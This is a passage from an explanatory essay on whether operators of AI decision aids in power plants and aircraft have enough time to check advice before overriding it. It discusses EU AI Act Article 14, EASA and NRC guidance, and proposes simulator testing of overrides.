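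The plant operator may have less time to check than the schedule suggests. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. If the plant operator needs as long, she has 63 seconds left, which is still enough for the check. If the designer also delays the advice by 30 seconds to encourage checking, the operator has only 33 seconds left and can't complete the check.

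### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, the person in charge must have access to information about the system's capabilities and limitations, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to detect and deal with problems and stop or change its operation. Oversight measures should suit the risk and the setting. The article also covers disregarding or overriding a particular output.

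The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and safety components in the electricity supply. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law.

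The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In this non-binding guidance, EASA advises companies to consider how urgent a situation is in deciding when to give the user an explanation. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review nuclear control-room interfaces against NUREG-0700, which the commission last revised in July 2020. Its guidelines cover how the interface shows what automation is doing and how operators interact with it, but they don't bind plant owners as a regulation does. The commission's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, NUREG-1852, deals with time more directly. A plant owner who relies on such an action should show that operators have more time than the action takes, with a margin for uncertainty.

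### A right to override without time to use it

Saghafian and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene. With 20 seconds left, the operator in the plant example still has the power to reject the aid's advice, but she can no longer get the knowledge she needs to tell whether it is wrong.

Olson argues that a pilot's authority to override automation is limited when doing so demands more than a person can do, such as judging the output of a very complex planning aid. In a study Olson cites, pilots of highly automated aircraft reported problems with overriding the automation. More than three quarters involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. Operators under time pressure can't use an override that takes longer to program than the time they have left.

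An override can still have some value when the operator has no time to check the recommendation. She may already know that a maintenance crew replaced a valve that morning and can immediately reject a diagnosis that the valve is worn. But people who override on a hunch will also reject good advice, which is why pilots must follow collision alerts. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for oversight measures that suit the risk and the setting, so a company could argue that a simple stop button is enough for a fast-moving process.

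That argument is weak if the company relies on the button as a safeguard against the aid's errors. Article 14 is meant to ensure effective oversight, and a person who can't judge the advice in time provides little oversight. People can oversee such a system more effectively before the emergency, by testing it, deciding which actions it may take and setting when it must stop. They can also review its decisions afterwards. Under the Act's wording, it is debatable how far such measures can replace a person's judgement during the emergency.

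A company can find out whether its override works by giving trained operators wrong recommendations in a simulator, with realistic deadlines and other work to do. If only two of 20 operators notice the error and intervene in time, the company should not list the override as its main protection against that error.
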